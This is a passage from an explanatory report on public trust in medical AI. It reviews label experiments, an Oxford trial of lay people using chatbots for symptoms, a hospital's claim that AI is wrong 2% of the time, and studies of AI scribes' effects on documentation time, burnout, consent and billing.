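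A fair test would involve asking the same people about one task at home and in a clinic. Pew's June survey came close with lab results. It found that 20% of adults used a chatbot to understand them, and more than half were open to AI explaining them as part of their care if a human reviewed its work. For this task, at least, more people would accept supervised AI from a clinic than currently use a chatbot at home.

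## Experiments on trust in medical AI and on decisions made with it

Repeated experiments have found that people rate identical medical advice lower, though usually only slightly, when they believe AI helped to write it. Experiments on what people do with a chatbot's advice are more concerning. In a large trial at the University of Oxford, people who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario did no better than people who used their normal sources, even though the chatbots usually identified the condition when researchers gave them the full case.

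### Measuring the effect of the word "AI"

A poll on medical AI measures people's reactions to AI together with everything they associate with it. Someone who rejects AI in diagnosis may expect worse advice, a colder manner or a doctor who pays less attention. An experiment can hold those things constant. Researchers give all participants the same medical advice, but tell a random half that it came from a doctor and the other half that it came from AI. Random assignment should make the two groups alike in age, health and attitude to technology, so if their ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

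Researchers often report the size of such a difference as Cohen's *d*:

d = (average rating in group A − average rating in group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical distance between one person's rating and the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve and *d* is 0.25, about 60% of the people in the higher-rating group are above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

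### Early evidence of resistance

The best-known experiments date from before ChatGPT, when few people could have pictured a modern chatbot. *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less likely to use health care from an automated provider than from a human one, and would pay less for it. According to NYU Stern's *Patients Are Resistant to Medical AI and Prefer Human Medical Providers*, "medical AI" in this research covered any machine that uses an algorithm or statistical model for tasks such as perception, reasoning or conversation in patient care.

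Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the belief that a machine overlooks what is particular to each patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI more strongly. The effect of uniqueness neglect disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the care was for someone else, and when AI only helped a human provider decide.

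Other researchers disputed how far the resistance went. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, looked again at three of the experiments, in which people compared two providers on a seven-point scale. A score of 4 meant no preference, and a higher score meant a preference for the second provider. When both were equally accurate, people leaned toward the human. When the computer had the better record, they preferred the computer:

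| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Deciding whether a case is an emergency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, Longoni and colleagues (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They see resistance as one consideration among several, which a lower cost or a better record can outweigh. The two sides therefore mostly agree about the data, which show that people prefer a human if all else is equal but that better performance can change their minds.

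As described in its published form, Ohio State's question includes no information about how accurate the AI is, so respondents have to estimate this themselves. If their estimates fell between 2024 and 2026, openness could have fallen even if they had not come to dislike machines more in themselves.

### Advice from a doctor, an AI or both

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), Reis, Reis and Kunde tested chatbot-style advice in two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read short exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, reflux disease and agoraphobia (a fear of places that are hard to leave). The researchers told one group that a doctor had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a doctor and an AI had worked together. All three groups read the same text, which ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted and a doctor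 had edited, so only the third description was accurate.

In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities found advice with the AI label less reliable (*d* = 0.28) and less empathetic (*d* = 0.27) than advice with the doctor label, but just as easy to understand. The second experiment, with 1,230 people who matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, produced the same pattern. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought AI was involved (*d* ≥ 0.31).

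At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the fictitious service that had supposedly produced the answers. In the doctor group 19.3% did so, compared with 18.5% in the AI group and 22.9% in the group that saw both, differences that could be due to chance. Saving a link takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to taking the advice. Still, the result shows that the label can make people trust advice less without making them less curious about the tool. Surveys of chatbot users have found a similar combination of doubt and use.

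The result for doctor and AI together is harder to explain. Reis and colleagues found that a doctor's involvement did not improve ratings of AI advice. But participants in Longoni's experiments did not resist AI that only supported a human decision, and human review made a very large difference in Pew's poll. Part of the reason may be that each participant in the Reis experiments saw only one label, so they could not compare supervised AI with unsupervised AI as Pew's respondents could.

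How the work is divided between AI and doctor may also matter. In the second Reis experiment, a chatbot produced the advice and a doctor revised it, which gave the doctor the weaker role. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking* (2026), a national survey experiment in China, varied how much of a family doctor's work AI did. People's intention to seek care was fairly stable when AI did a little of the work but fell sharply once AI became the main decision-maker. Describing the AI as a specialized medical system made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it.

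These results suggest that a promise of "human review" may reassure people only if they believe the human is in charge. Gallup's wording, in which a clinician can override the AI, makes that clearer than the statement that a doctor has "revised and supplemented" a chatbot's answer.

### American experiments since 2025

In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the same German-led team, Reis, Reis and Kunde, then tested how Americans view doctors who use AI. In January 2025, they showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were identical except that some mentioned that the doctor used AI for either administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average willingness to make an appointment, on a scale from 1 to 5.

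| Use of AI in the advertisement | Willingness to make an appointment | *d* compared with no mention |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.61 | |
| Administration | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| Diagnosis | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| Treatment | 3.15 | 0.41 |

People also considered the doctors who used AI less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic. Even administrative AI had this effect, which is surprising because polls show that people accept such uses far more readily than AI in diagnosis. But the findings are compatible, since a patient may be comfortable with software that takes notes and still slightly prefer a doctor who does not advertise it.

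The type of use may also matter. Willingness was 0.16 points lower for diagnosis than for administration, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With about 320 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) comes closest to replicating the earlier label experiments in the United States. In July 2025, the researchers showed 1,502 adults from a commercial survey panel advice on eating eggs when one has high cholesterol, going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and freezing eggs to have children later. Participants believed that the advice came from a licensed nurse, a specially trained "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

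For the advice on cholesterol and chest discomfort, the nurse's average credibility was 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for the AI nurse. The difference between the two AI sources could be due to chance. Developers may therefore gain little trust just by calling a chatbot a medical specialist, although the Chinese experiment found some benefit.

The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues gave some participants advice that most people would expect and others advice that was accurate but went against common sense. In the chest discomfort case, the expected advice was to seek emergency care, and the other was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. The expected advice scored 0.34 points higher overall and 0.48 points higher in the chest discomfort case. This gap did not depend on whether the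 advice was attributed to a nurse or an AI.

Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were skeptical of doctors and confident in managing their own health rated the AI nurse as somewhat more competent than others did. The correlation was only 0.18, so skepticism accounts for about 3% of the variation in those ratings, and there was no such link for ChatGPT. This is weak support for the idea that distrust of doctors leads people to use chatbots.

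People who had experience with AI tools gave higher ratings to all the sources, including the human nurse, but the gap between their ratings of the nurse and the AI was not significantly smaller. Surveys have found that chatbot users trust AI health information far more than non-users do, but this experiment suggests that some of these users may just be more trusting of health advice in general.

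Reis's second experiment on advice and Landrum's experiment both excluded people who could not correctly name the source of the advice. The results therefore apply to people who noticed the label. Patients may skim past a line about AI at the bottom of a message, and it would then affect them less.

Some experiments also bear on the idea that people accept AI more easily when they feel in control. *Feeling powerful and less emotional* (2026) reports that people who had done an exercise designed to make them feel powerful were less averse to medical AI. One experiment used role-play, and another used a task meant to bring the feeling of power to mind. But a general feeling of power differs from control over a particular tool, and no participant chose between a chatbot at home and the same software in a clinic.

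### Patients preferred AI's replies until they heard who wrote them

Label experiments are designed to exclude any real difference between what doctors and AI write, but researchers at Duke University varied both the text and the label. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed members of the Duke health system's patient advisory committee in late 2023. The survey used three hypothetical patient messages: a refill request, a question about a side effect and a question about a possible cancer on a scan.

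For each of three messages, doctors wrote one reply and GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, wrote another. The researchers then attached a statement that a human had written the reply, a statement that AI had, or no statement. Some of the statements were deliberately false. There were 18 combinations of message, author and disclosure, and each of the 1,455 respondents received up to three.

Respondents rated the AI's replies higher than the human ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale and by 0.43 points on how cared for they felt. The AI's replies were longer and more detailed. Regardless of the real author, replies labeled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower on satisfaction than those labeled as human-written, and 0.09 points lower than unlabeled ones. Replies labeled as human-written did no better than unlabeled ones, which suggests that people assumed a human author unless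 told otherwise.

The effects of text and label did not depend on each other to any measurable degree, so it is possible to combine them:

advantage of an openly AI-written reply = 0.30 − 0.13 = 0.17 points

On these figures, disclosure reduced the advantage of the AI's text, but patients would still be slightly happier with an honestly labeled AI reply than with an honestly labeled doctor's reply. The label's effect was small in percentage terms, with 78% satisfied after an AI label and 82% after a human one.

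The effect of the label was about the same for a refill as for a possible cancer, although Cavalier and colleagues had expected people to mind AI more in serious cases. Polls show large differences between tasks. The topic may have mattered less to the Duke respondents because the task was always answering a message.

In a follow-up survey, 893 of the respondents ranked five ways to disclose the use of AI. The most popular disclosure, which a third ranked first, was that Dr. T. wrote the message "with the support of automated tools". This wording names the doctor as the author and avoids the term "AI". The respondents did not rate replies containing these disclosures, so the survey does not show whether this wording would remove the loss of satisfaction.

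The respondents were volunteers with a median age of 57, and about 80% of those who reported their education level had a college degree. They judged messages to imaginary patients. A newer model would probably write better replies than GPT-3.5 did, but people who now read AI-written text every day may have tired of its style.

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (2026), a research review, concludes that people often favor AI's answers to general questions but may still prefer a doctor's answer on a specific case. In one of the studies it covers, health care professionals chose the chatbot's answer 78.6% of the time, but this is weak evidence of what patients prefer.

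*Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship* (2026), from Ohio University, not Ohio State, describes a survey experiment with 655 people from an online crowdsourcing marketplace. It found that openness about using AI increased trust in the provider, which seems to contradict Duke's result on disclosure. Both results could be right if the experiments made different comparisons. At Duke, people who saw no label had no reason to suspect AI. If the Ohio University participants knew that the doctor used AI and learned only whether the doctor had been open about it, they were judging the doctor's honesty. A hospital that hides its use of AI could therefore keep patients slightly happier at first but lose some of their trust if they find out.

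### When people decide with a chatbot's help

Trust in medical AI is useful only if the advice helps. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether it does in a randomized trial with 1,298 UK adults. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the trial as the largest study of its kind with real users.

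Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed which of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, was best for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 answers.

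The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the three models. The table compares the results with and without human users.

| Result | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
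| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people with chatbots. If about a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, about 47% of the control group's did. The groups did not differ significantly on the course of action. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

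Some of the loss occurred because people did not tell the chatbot enough. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message left out information the chatbot needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors learn to ask for such details because patients often do not know which symptoms matter.

Participants lost even more information between the chatbot's suggestions and their final answers. The chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, but participants left it out in about half or more of those cases. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

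The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would not have revealed these problems. The models generally passed multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams on the same conditions, but their scores were a poor guide to how well people did with the models' help. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI programs that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

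The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. It is unclear how much better people would do with current ones. Greater medical knowledge would help little with naming conditions, because the models on their own already named them in about 95% of cases. It could help more with choosing a course of action, which the models got right only 56% of the time. The largest gains would probably come from a chatbot that asks better questions and makes its main recommendation hard to miss. Only a trial with real users can show whether newer chatbots do this well enough.

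Using imaginary cases could bias the result in either direction. Participants had a written description of the important symptoms, which a real patient might not notice or mention. But they were paid only £2.25 and were in no danger, so they had less reason to ask follow-up questions than someone in pain.

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports that people trust AI's medical advice too much even when its accuracy is low. In the Oxford trial, people often ignored correct suggestions. Both results are possible because someone without medical training has few ways to tell good advice from bad, and so may reject good advice and accept bad. The finding is also consistent with the label experiments, because the word "AI" lowers trust a little, but a detailed answer that fits what the reader already expects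 can raise it by more.

### The claim that AI is wrong 2% of the time

In Ohio State Wexner Medical Center's April release, Ravi Tripathi, who interprets the survey for the hospital, says, "We know that 2% of the time AI is going to be inaccurate", or will potentially hallucinate, meaning it will make something up. The release gives no source for this figure and does not specify which AI, which task or what counts as inaccurate.

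No single error rate could apply to all of medical AI. The Oxford trial shows how much the rate varies even when the ten scenarios stay the same:

| Who answered | Task | Share of answers that missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | Name at least one relevant condition | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | Name at least one relevant condition | 5.3% |
| Command R+ alone | Name at least one relevant condition | 9.2% |
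| GPT-4o alone | Choose the right course of action | 35.3% |
| Llama 3 alone | Choose the right course of action | 51.2% |
| People using any of the three | Name at least one relevant condition | Over 65.5% |

Llama 3 had the lowest error rate on one task and was wrong more than half the time on another. A model passed the first task if its answer included at least one relevant condition, even if it also listed several irrelevant ones. A stricter rule would have counted more of the same answers as errors.

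Chatbots' accuracy also depends on the kind of question. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports on a test in which versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, DeepSeek and Grok from February 2025 answered questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They did better on closed questions, which call for a short, definite answer, than on open ones. Nicholas Tiller of the Lundquist Institute in California published the test in *BMJ Open*, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. He chose questions that would stress-test the chatbots, so his results probably overstate the errors in everyday use.

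Tripathi's 2% figure might be accurate for some narrow task, such as transcribing speech or summarizing a record, or it might be a rough way of saying that AI is usually right but not always. It is far too low to describe what happens when people ask chatbots about their symptoms, at least for the models in the Oxford trial. Newer models would have to be tested with real users before anyone could give a figure for them.

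Even a true rate of 2% would add up for someone who uses a chatbot often. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one in *k* answers would be:

chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.98^k

The chance of getting at least one wrong answer is 18% for ten answers and 64% for fifty. In practice, errors cluster on difficult questions, so some people would get several and others none. Their harm depends on the subject, since a wrong fact about vitamins rarely matters as much as a missed hemorrhage.

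Tripathi used the figure to warn patients against following AI without a doctor. The warning is reasonable, but the figure weakens it, because many people would accept advice that is right 98% of the time.

### How the label effect compares with the fall in openness

It is possible to put Ohio State's result on roughly the same scale as the experiments. Suppose that attitudes to AI in health care follow a bell curve and that people call themselves open if their attitude is above a fixed point. The shift in the average attitude that would lower openness from 52% to 42% is then:

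shift = z(0.52) − z(0.42) ≈ 0.05 − (−0.20) = 0.25 standard deviations

Here *z* converts a share of the population into a position on the bell curve. A fall of 5 to 15 points corresponds to a shift of about 0.13 to 0.38 standard deviations. The decline over 20 months was therefore about as large as the effect of telling people that AI helped write their medical advice, or that a doctor uses AI for administration. When opinion is evenly divided, a small change in the average attitude can move a poll by ten points.

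The two may have different causes even though they are similar in size. None of the experiments measured how attitudes changed between 2024 and 2026. The Duke survey dates from late 2023, the advertisement experiment from January 2025 and Landrum's from July 2025, and each used different materials and questions. The effect could look larger in one study than in another because people rated a doctor instead of a message.

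Most of the participants had also volunteered for online studies or a patient committee. Random assignment still makes the comparison between labels fair. But as with an opt-in poll, the participants' overall level of trust in AI is a poor estimate of the public's.

Reis and colleagues could test whether resistance to AI itself has increased by showing the same advertisements to a new sample and checking whether the gap between doctors who mention AI and doctors who don't has grown since January 2025. They would need more people than last time, because with about 320 in each group, the margin of error on a change in *d* is about 0.22, almost as large as the whole shift that Ohio State's figures imply.

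## Measurements of AI's effect on efficiency in clinics

Ambient documentation saves clinicians some time on notes, up to about 20 minutes a day in the best studies, and many feel less exhausted. Patients benefit less. Visits are about as long as before, clinicians see only slightly more people, and bills may go up. Public belief in AI's efficiency fell from 64% to 55% while the evidence that it speeds up at least one task was getting stronger.

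### Ohio State's pilot

The hospital's trial of DAX Copilot lasted about eight weeks and covered primary care, cardiology, and obstetrics and gynecology. Ohio State Wexner Medical Center reported that the software saved "up to four minutes per visit" and that 80% of the 24 clinicians, or about 19, completed the pilot. In the first two weeks of the wider rollout in July 2024, 100 clinicians regained 64 hours. For each clinician, that is:

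64 hours × 60 / 100 = 38.4 minutes in two weeks

A saving of 38 minutes over two weeks is just under four minutes per working day, about the same as the hospital's figure for a single visit. At four minutes a visit, a clinician would save 38 minutes in fewer than ten visits. Either the clinicians seldom used the software in those two weeks, or it usually saved much less than four minutes per visit. A clinician who saw 20 patients a week and used it every time would have saved about one minute per visit.

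The pilot is weak evidence because it had no control group of similar clinicians working without the software. Clinicians may get faster for other reasons, such as simpler cases or knowing that the hospital is timing them. The result would also overstate the improvement if the software slowed down the five or so clinicians who dropped out and the hospital left them out of its calculation. Ohio State also said that patient satisfaction had improved, but gave no figures.

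### Trials with a comparison group

In the first randomized trial, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to DAX Copilot, a competing product called Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users became 41 seconds faster per note, while the control group became 18 seconds faster with no new software. In a pilot without a control group, such as Ohio State's, the full 41 seconds would have appeared to be Nabla's effect.

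*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of a product called Abridge at the University of Wisconsin. Three groups, totaling 66 clinicians, received Abridge one after another in random order, so the clinicians still waiting served as the comparison.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), was not randomized. It covered 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems, 1,809 of whom received ambient documentation. The researchers subtracted the change among clinicians without the software from the change among those who received it. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

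In a smaller study in Singapore, trained observers timed nine clinicians over 169 consultations, some with an ambient AI scribe and some without (Tan, 2026, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*).

| Study | Product | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | DAX Copilot | 1.7% less, could be chance |
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | 9.5% less |
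| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | About 20 minutes less per day |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Several, including DAX Copilot | 16 minutes less per 8 hours of scheduled patient care, or about 10% |
| Tan | The hospital's own | 0.8 minutes less per consultation, or 15% |

DAX Copilot, the product Ohio State chose, may still save time despite the trial's result, because physicians used it in only 33.5% of their visits and the trial averaged over all of them. If the whole effect came from those visits, the 1.7% saving would become about 5% per visit, and the most favorable end of the margin of error would become about 28%. Notes in the other two groups took about four and a half minutes before the trial, so even a 28% saving would be about 75 seconds. A four-minute saving would remove almost the entire task, although Ohio State may have counted other paperwork too.

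In the five-system study, a simple before-and-after comparison would have understated the software's benefit. After the rollouts began, documentation time fell by about 7 minutes per 8 patient hours among clinicians who received the software and rose by about 7 minutes among the rest. The two groups' changes differed by about 13 minutes before adjustment and about 16 minutes after it.

Time savings also depend on how much clinicians use the software. Those who used it in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes per 8 patient hours, but only about a third of the clinicians with access used it that often. They may also have been the clinicians it suited best.

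Results from outside ordinary clinics can raise expectations too high. In a simulation with primary care providers, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found a 69% reduction in documentation time, about seven times the reduction in the five-system study. Headlines also often give the best case. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports that after-hours charting there fell by "up to" 16.6%, which leaves the typical saving unclear.

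Clinicians' own estimates of the time saved also tend to be high. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group where most providers reported saving hours each week outside clinic time. The record system showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week, and only among the heavier users.

Emergency departments, where Ohio State planned to use the software next, have had mixed results. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a research review, covers one department where documentation during shifts took 28% less time with DAX Copilot, though clinicians used it for only 11% of eligible patients. In another, physicians using an AI product spent 4.3 minutes in the notes of adult patients, compared with 1.8 minutes when a human scribe wrote the notes for them. Replacing human scribes with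 software may therefore save a hospital money but leave its doctors spending more time on notes.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, an August 2026 review, combined the available studies and rated the certainty of the evidence on time savings as low. The average effect was a small reduction in time, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a substantial increase.

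### Exhaustion and errors

The effect on burnout looks larger than the effect on time, especially in studies without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* covers 263 clinicians in six health systems. Among those in outpatient clinics, the burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. At Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, it fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days, according to *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*.

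The randomized trials support a smaller improvement in burnout. In Wisconsin, burnout scores fell by 0.44 points on a scale from 1 to 5. At UCLA, they improved by about 7% compared with the control group. But the medical group that saved 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

Clinicians at UCLA who used DAX Copilot reported less work exhaustion than the control group, even though they saved no measurable time. This may be because checking a draft is less tiring than writing a note while listening to a patient. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of the five-system study, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings are unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout. Enthusiasm for the software may also have affected the results, because clinicians in these trials knew whether they had it.

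UCLA physicians reported that AI-drafted notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often missing information or wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event in the trial. An internist in Ohio State's pilot also noticed wrong pronouns and mistaken words, which he found easy to fix. Omissions are harder to catch than wrong words because the clinician has to remember what is missing. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) found few independent studies of accuracy. Some products do not keep the recording, so a hospital may have nothing to check the note against.

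### What patients experienced

The clearest benefit for patients is more attention from clinicians. In the Singapore study, clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the consultation with the software and 70% without it. Of 39 patients surveyed, 27 felt that the doctor focused on them more, and none expressed discomfort with the technology. The Wisconsin researchers interviewed 20 patients, who described more attentive clinicians, clearer explanations and more readable notes. Both groups were small. The Wisconsin team had invited 856 people, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested.

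In Singapore, neither consultation length nor the total time a clinician spent per patient changed by a statistically significant amount. A patient might therefore have a better conversation but not think of it as a gain in efficiency.

Weekly visits per clinician fell in both groups once the rollouts began, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who received the software and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the rest. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that the software added 0.49 visits per clinician per week, or about one every two weeks, but this reflects a smaller decline rather than an increase. Patients trying to book an appointment would therefore hardly have noticed an improvement.

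### How often patients refuse

Few patients refuse when a clinician asks to record them. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% agreed and 22 declined, which implies about 27,500 requests. At UCLA, fewer than 10% declined. Both consent rates are far higher than the 70% of respondents in Ohio State's 2024 poll who said they were comfortable with AI note-taking.

Even if only half of the Wisconsin patients were open to AI in their care, and all the refusals came from the other half, that other half still consented to more than 99.8% of requests. Low openness in a national poll therefore does not necessarily lead to many refusals in a clinic. There, a doctor the patient usually trusts asks about one limited task, and refusing can be awkward.

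The recorded rates probably overstate acceptance. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, an interview study, found that physicians sometimes do not mention the software when they expect a patient to be uneasy, so those patients have no chance to refuse. Other patients agree at first but ask the doctor to turn it off during the visit. The Government Accountability Office also warns that clinics may not always tell patients about the recording.

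Consent also depends on how much patients are told. For *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues surveyed 103 patients of a New York health system who had experience with the software. After a brief description, 81.6% consented, but only 55.3% did when the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

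The sample was small and well educated, and the patients were responding to a survey, not to a doctor in an exam room. Still, the 26-point drop suggests that some patients in clinics consent only because they haven't heard the details. About 41% said they would be more likely to censor themselves about sexual health during a recorded visit, and 35% about mental health, so recording can make a patient's medical history less complete.

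### What physicians report

Physicians became more positive about AI while the public's belief in its efficiency fell. In the American Medical Association's early 2026 survey, 76% of physicians saw an advantage for patient care, up from 69% in 2024 and 65% in 2023. They expected the greatest benefits in diagnosis and work efficiency. Forty percent were equally excited and concerned, and the greatest concerns were patient privacy and the relationship between patients and physicians.

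The association's headline figure of over 80% of physicians using AI is too high. In the detailed results, 72% used AI for at least one of 17 listed purposes, and another 9% were not sure which AI tools their practice offered. The 72% is still nearly double the 38% in 2023, though the 2023 survey listed fewer purposes and did not separate unsure physicians from those who used no AI.

Only 1,342 of the 1,692 physicians answered the question on use, and the association included some people who did not finish the survey. Physicians interested in AI may have been more willing to take part. All the answers are self-reported, so the 76% measures physicians' beliefs about patient care and cannot show that care improved.

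The survey also suggests how seldom patients encounter ambient documentation. Only 28% of physicians used AI for visit notes, charts or billing codes, up from 21% in 2024. The most common use was summarizing medical research, which patients do not see. The trials give an idea of how often physicians with ambient documentation actually use it, from about a third of visits at UCLA to 71% of notes for the typical Wisconsin clinician:

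- 28% × 33.5% ≈ 9% of visits
- 28% × 71% ≈ 20% of visits

By this rough estimate, between one in eleven and one in five visits involve the software. The true share could be lower, since some of the 28% use AI only for billing codes or charts.

### Why the savings may not reach patients

Most adults in Ohio State's 2024 poll wanted AI to shorten waits, but saving time on notes shortens waits only if the clinic uses that time for more appointments. Sixteen minutes saved across a day of patients does not create a free slot, and much of the note-writing happens after the patient has left. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians may spend the time answering messages, reviewing records and following up on test results. These tasks help patients, but a patient who gets a faster reply has no way to know that note-taking software contributed to it.

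The extra visits would shorten waits slowly. A clinician who gains 0.49 visits a week gains about 25 a year, roughly one week's appointments. If demand stayed the same, a four-week wait would fall to about three weeks after a year, but new patients could easily fill the extra appointments.

Estimates of the time saved also vary widely. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) estimates about two hours per physician per year, based on a rollout with over 2.5 million uses. At the rate in the five-system study, a clinician would save that much in less than eight full days of seeing patients. If the two-hour average includes many physicians who rarely used the software, that could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

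Software that records every problem a patient mentions can make paperwork easier but also raise bills. US doctors charge for an office visit according to its complexity, and the note has to justify the level they choose. A more complete note can support a higher level for the same visit, so the insurer pays more, as does a patient who owes a percentage of the charge. Insurers may later raise premiums for everyone.

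The institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, cites a hospital system where the most complex category of visits by established patients grew by 5% and the next most complex by 7%. Revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month. Fierce Healthcare's *Rush, McLeod Health and FMOL Health report revenue gains* quotes an executive who credited an 18% increase in patient volume as well as billing levels. Those figures come from customers of Suki, which makes the software. The five-system study found a much smaller gain of $167 a month.

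The consulting firm PwC expects medical costs for employer health plans to rise by 9% in 2027. It counts providers' use of AI documentation among the largest causes, according to Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026). Companies that make billing tools blame the billing system instead, as LaPointe (2026) describes in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. Both sides have money at stake, and the Government Accountability Office considers the overall effect on spending uncertain.

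In Wisconsin, professional coders checked how well 6,110 notes supported the diagnoses on the bill. Notes written with the software scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for the others. Some of the increase in bills may therefore come from doctors fully recording work they had always done, rather than from exaggeration, though patients would still pay more for what seemed to be the same visit.

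Hospitals can also keep the savings from greater efficiency without charging patients less. The University of Wisconsin's health system cut the number of providers using remote human scribes from 250 to 35 and reduced its costs by $4.4 million. It planned to use savings on scribes to fund the AI software and cut its budget by $2 million.

Hospitals use AI to write prior authorization requests to insurers, and insurers use it to review them. Each round costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and a provider $20 to $30. At a Peterson Health Technology Institute workshop in January 2026, several participants described "bot wars", in which automated systems on both sides multiply the messages about a single request. The institute concluded that AI may have made each organization's share of the work cheaper but had not reduced the total cost. A patient waiting for approval could therefore see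 no improvement even if the hospital and the insurer both handled their paperwork faster.

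## Explanations offered for the fall

No single explanation accounts for the ten-point fall in openness. Confidence in the medical system and in technology companies fell over roughly the same period, which could explain part of it. General concern about AI had already leveled off before the first wave, and people's confidence in their own doctors held steady. Ohio State attributes the fall to a hype cycle, but that explanation depends on a forecast that nobody can check yet. People may also have understood the term "AI" differently in 2026.

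### The hype cycle

Ravi Tripathi of Ohio State Wexner Medical Center attributes the fall to people expecting a new technology to solve every medical problem and then learning its limits. He expects openness to start rising again within two to five years (2028 to 2031), as people learn what AI is good for and it becomes commonplace.

The model comes from Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology advisory firm Gartner, who drew the curve in 1995. It plots expectations against time. Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) describes five phases:

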